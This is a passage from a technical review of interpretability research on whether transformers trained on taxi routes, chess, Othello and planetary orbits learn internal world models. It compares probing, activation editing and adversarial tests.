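They confirmed this by keeping pairs of 12-turn histories fixed and changing only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 when the destination was one to four turns away. It was 0.167 when the destination was more than 60 turns away, although the positions decoded from both histories were still correct in nearly every case. The test largely measured whether the network could keep choosing turns that exist on the map over a long ride.

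A high compression score can also be misleading. Beckmann and colleagues tracked a smaller network through training. After 200 steps, its compression score was 0.404, although only 1.8% of its rides avoided illegal turns. At that stage, the network gave similar answers after both histories, but most of them were wrong. After 300,000 steps, 95% of rides avoided illegal turns, but the compression score was only 0.484.

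Reaching the destination depends on another part of the network, which encodes the direction of the goal. Removing this information reduced the share of distant destinations the model reached from 94% to 23%, while more than 99% of its turns remained legal. Someone who judged the internal map by whether taxis arrived would have wrongly attributed this drop to the map.

The random-walk network is still unreliable. It fails to meet Vafa and colleagues' definition of recovery, which requires accepting exactly the legal sequences. But Beckmann and colleagues' results contradict the stronger conclusion that its failures come from an incoherent map.

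### Networks trained on shortest routes

The same analysis gave a very different result for the other two Manhattan networks.

| Measure | Shortest routes | With traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where position edits usually work | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection decoded correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |

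The original criticism may therefore hold for these two networks, but this is uncertain because the method of extracting directions matters here too. On the shortest-routes network, a separately trained probe decoded the position with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for averages. Yet edits using the probe's directions succeeded only 20.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for edits using averages. The network holds some information about position, but perhaps not in a form that controls its turns across the whole map.

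The amount of training does not obviously explain the difference, because the traffic network processed about 8.4 billion tokens, counting repeats, while the random-walk network of the same size processed 4.7 billion. Random walks include turns that no efficient route would take, so predicting them requires knowing more of the streets.

### Chess games designed to cause errors

Balogh and Jelasity searched for failures more aggressively. They call a network *sound* if its top choice is legal after every legal history, so one counterexample shows that it is unsound. Their 24 chess networks covered six collections of games and four training objectives. An adversary played White against each network. On every turn, it tried each legal move and chose the one that made the network give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

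All 24 networks made illegal moves. The table shows the results for a network trained to predict the next token on ten million random games. In ordinary test games, 99.86% of its moves were legal.

| Opponent | Games that ended in an error |
|---|---|
| None (the network plays both sides) | 26.3% |
| Random legal moves | 67.3% |
| The adversary | 97.2% |

Networks trained on human games seemed harder to beat when play began with a familiar opening. The adversary beat the one trained on 16 million Lichess games in just under 40% of attempts from such openings, but in 86% when the games started with 60 random moves. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that this network usually steers play towards familiar positions, which hides its weaknesses.

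Some of these errors are weak evidence about the internal board. About half of the adversary's successes against the network in the table were false predictions that the game was over. Many other errors came after move 150, the maximum game length in training. Balogh and Jelasity take the sudden failures at that point as a sign that the networks lack an abstract board. A simpler explanation is that GPT-2 networks learn a separate vector for each input position, and the vectors for positions beyond the training length were never trained. But this cannot explain all the errors, because 24 other networks, which use the LLaMA design, made most of their errors before move 150.

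The kinds of illegal move are also informative. If a network moves a piece from an empty square, it is probably representing the board incorrectly. More often, the networks output moves for a piece that was there but could not legally move at that point, for example because the move would have left the king in check. This error could come from an incorrect representation of the board or from misapplying the rules to a correct one.

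### What a last-layer probe can show

Balogh and Jelasity argued against an internal board using probes that read only the last layer. The gradients of these probes were almost perpendicular to the gradients for the next move. In a different chess network, Karvonen's edits had almost no effect in the last layer but worked well in the middle layers. Balogh and Jelasity's result therefore doesn't settle whether earlier layers used the board.

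The networks that Balogh and Jelasity trained jointly with a board probe provide stronger evidence of a problem. With the larger collections of games, these probes decoded the board almost perfectly, but the networks were hardly any better at avoiding illegal moves. When Balogh and Jelasity steered the network trained on ten million random games towards positions that were hard for its probe to decode, 95% of its illegal moves were also illegal on the board decoded from its last layer. Joint training had made the board decodable without making the network use it to rule out illegal moves, though the earlier layers may still have used a less accurate version.

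### Learning new tasks from a few examples

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tried a different test of behaviour, based on how a network learns something new. A network that organises Othello games by their boards should find it natural to learn facts that depend only on the board. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled examples, and recorded its predictions on others. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If m(x) is the fine-tuned network's prediction for the move list x, and φ(x) is the board that x leads to, the two scores are

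respecting state = P(m(x) = m(x′)), for pairs with φ(x) = φ(x′)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)), for pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

They rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

| Transformer | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Untrained before fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.84 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the trained network does not rely on the board when it learns new tasks. But the untrained network, which cannot have contained a model of the Othello board, scored at least as well, so it is doubtful that the scores measure knowledge of the board. The test inputs were also a narrow sample, taken from 210 openings that play the same ten moves in different orders.

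Their results on more natural tasks suggest the opposite. They fine-tuned the same transformers to judge which player has more discs, which requires knowing who owns each disc. The network already trained on Othello moves reached 95.6% accuracy, and the untrained one reached 75.4%. The trained network had evidently learned something about ownership from the moves that it could reuse.

Vafa and colleagues also looked for what the networks might be relying on instead of the full board. The trained transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards that allow the same next moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards that don't, so it tended to treat two boards alike if they had the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the correct legal moves.

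Beckmann and colleagues replied that such grouping does not rule out a more detailed state. Early in training, 96% of the intersection directions in their smaller network lay closest to the average for intersections with the same legal turns, while only 22% of intersections could be decoded with at least 90% accuracy. By the end, these figures were 89% and 99.6%. The network first learned the groups and then learned to separate their members. A short round of fine-tuning might rely mainly on the groups even if the network also represents the individual members, though Beckmann and colleagues did not test this on Othello.

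### Planets, Kepler and Newton

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar experiment on planetary orbits. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted later positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues then tried to summarise the network's answers with a program that searches for formulas. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they applied the same procedure to a simple model that received the true masses and positions, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

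The result is good evidence that the network's force predictions were poor. It is weaker evidence for Vafa and colleagues' suggestion that the network applies different laws to different samples, since a formula search also returns odd and varying formulas when it has to fit inaccurate predictions. The force is also hard to predict from positions alone, because it depends on the planet's mass, m₁, which barely affects the planet's path around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving the network two true forces from each test orbit and by repeating the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, but the results were still poor.

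Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the format of the data. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. Every token started with its own random vector, so nothing in the input indicated that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. In the trained network, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86, which Liu and colleagues consider too inaccurate for computing distances. However, they examined only the token vectors, and the network's accurate predictions suggest that later layers had better information about position.

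Liu and colleagues then trained new transformers on coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added so that the networks would learn to cope with small errors. With a long history to work from, a transformer learned to fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions, as Kepler did. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, its activations represented forces. Newton's law makes a long history unnecessary, because two positions and the acceleration are enough to estimate the next position over a short interval Δt:

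next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

A network can therefore predict orbits well without representing forces, because the shape of the ellipse and the planet's place on it are also enough to predict the orbit. A network that fails a test for Newton's state may still represent a different one. Liu and colleagues used idealised orbits around a sun of fixed mass, so they showed what a transformer can learn under favourable conditions, but not that the original network had learned Kepler's version.

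### Finding the source of a disagreement

When internal evidence and behaviour disagree, researchers can decode the state just before an error and then try to correct it.

| Diagnosis | State decoded in ordinary runs | State decoded before the error | Effect of restoring the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state is missing | Wrong | Wrong | Little or none |
| The network misreads the state | Right | Wrong, and the output suits the wrong state | The error usually disappears |
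| The network uses the right state unreliably | Right | Right | Small, unless the edit makes the signal stronger than usual |

The random-walk network's illegal turns had more than one cause. In about 53% of these turns, a wrong intersection had the strongest signal, so the network represented the wrong position. In another 24%, the true intersection had the strongest signal, but weaker signals for other intersections raised the probability of an illegal turn.

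Missing state is the hardest diagnosis to establish, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong labels or the wrong layer. The networks trained on shortest routes are the best candidates for this diagnosis so far, since decoding, edits and behaviour all gave poor results.

Unusual inputs can also make the probe fail while the network's representation stays intact, as happened when the Sudoku probes' thresholds no longer suited a nearly full grid. Restoring the true state helps to show whether the probe or the representation failed. If only the probe is wrong, correcting the decoded state should not remove the network's error.

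Researchers have not examined the chess networks this way. They could train probes on the middle layers, using "mine" and "yours" as labels, and decode the board just before each illegal move the adversary forces. If the decoded board has a piece on the wrong square, and correcting that square in the network's activations makes it choose a legal move, the adversary succeeded by corrupting the network's internal board. If the decoded board is correct, the error is in how the network uses the board to choose a move.
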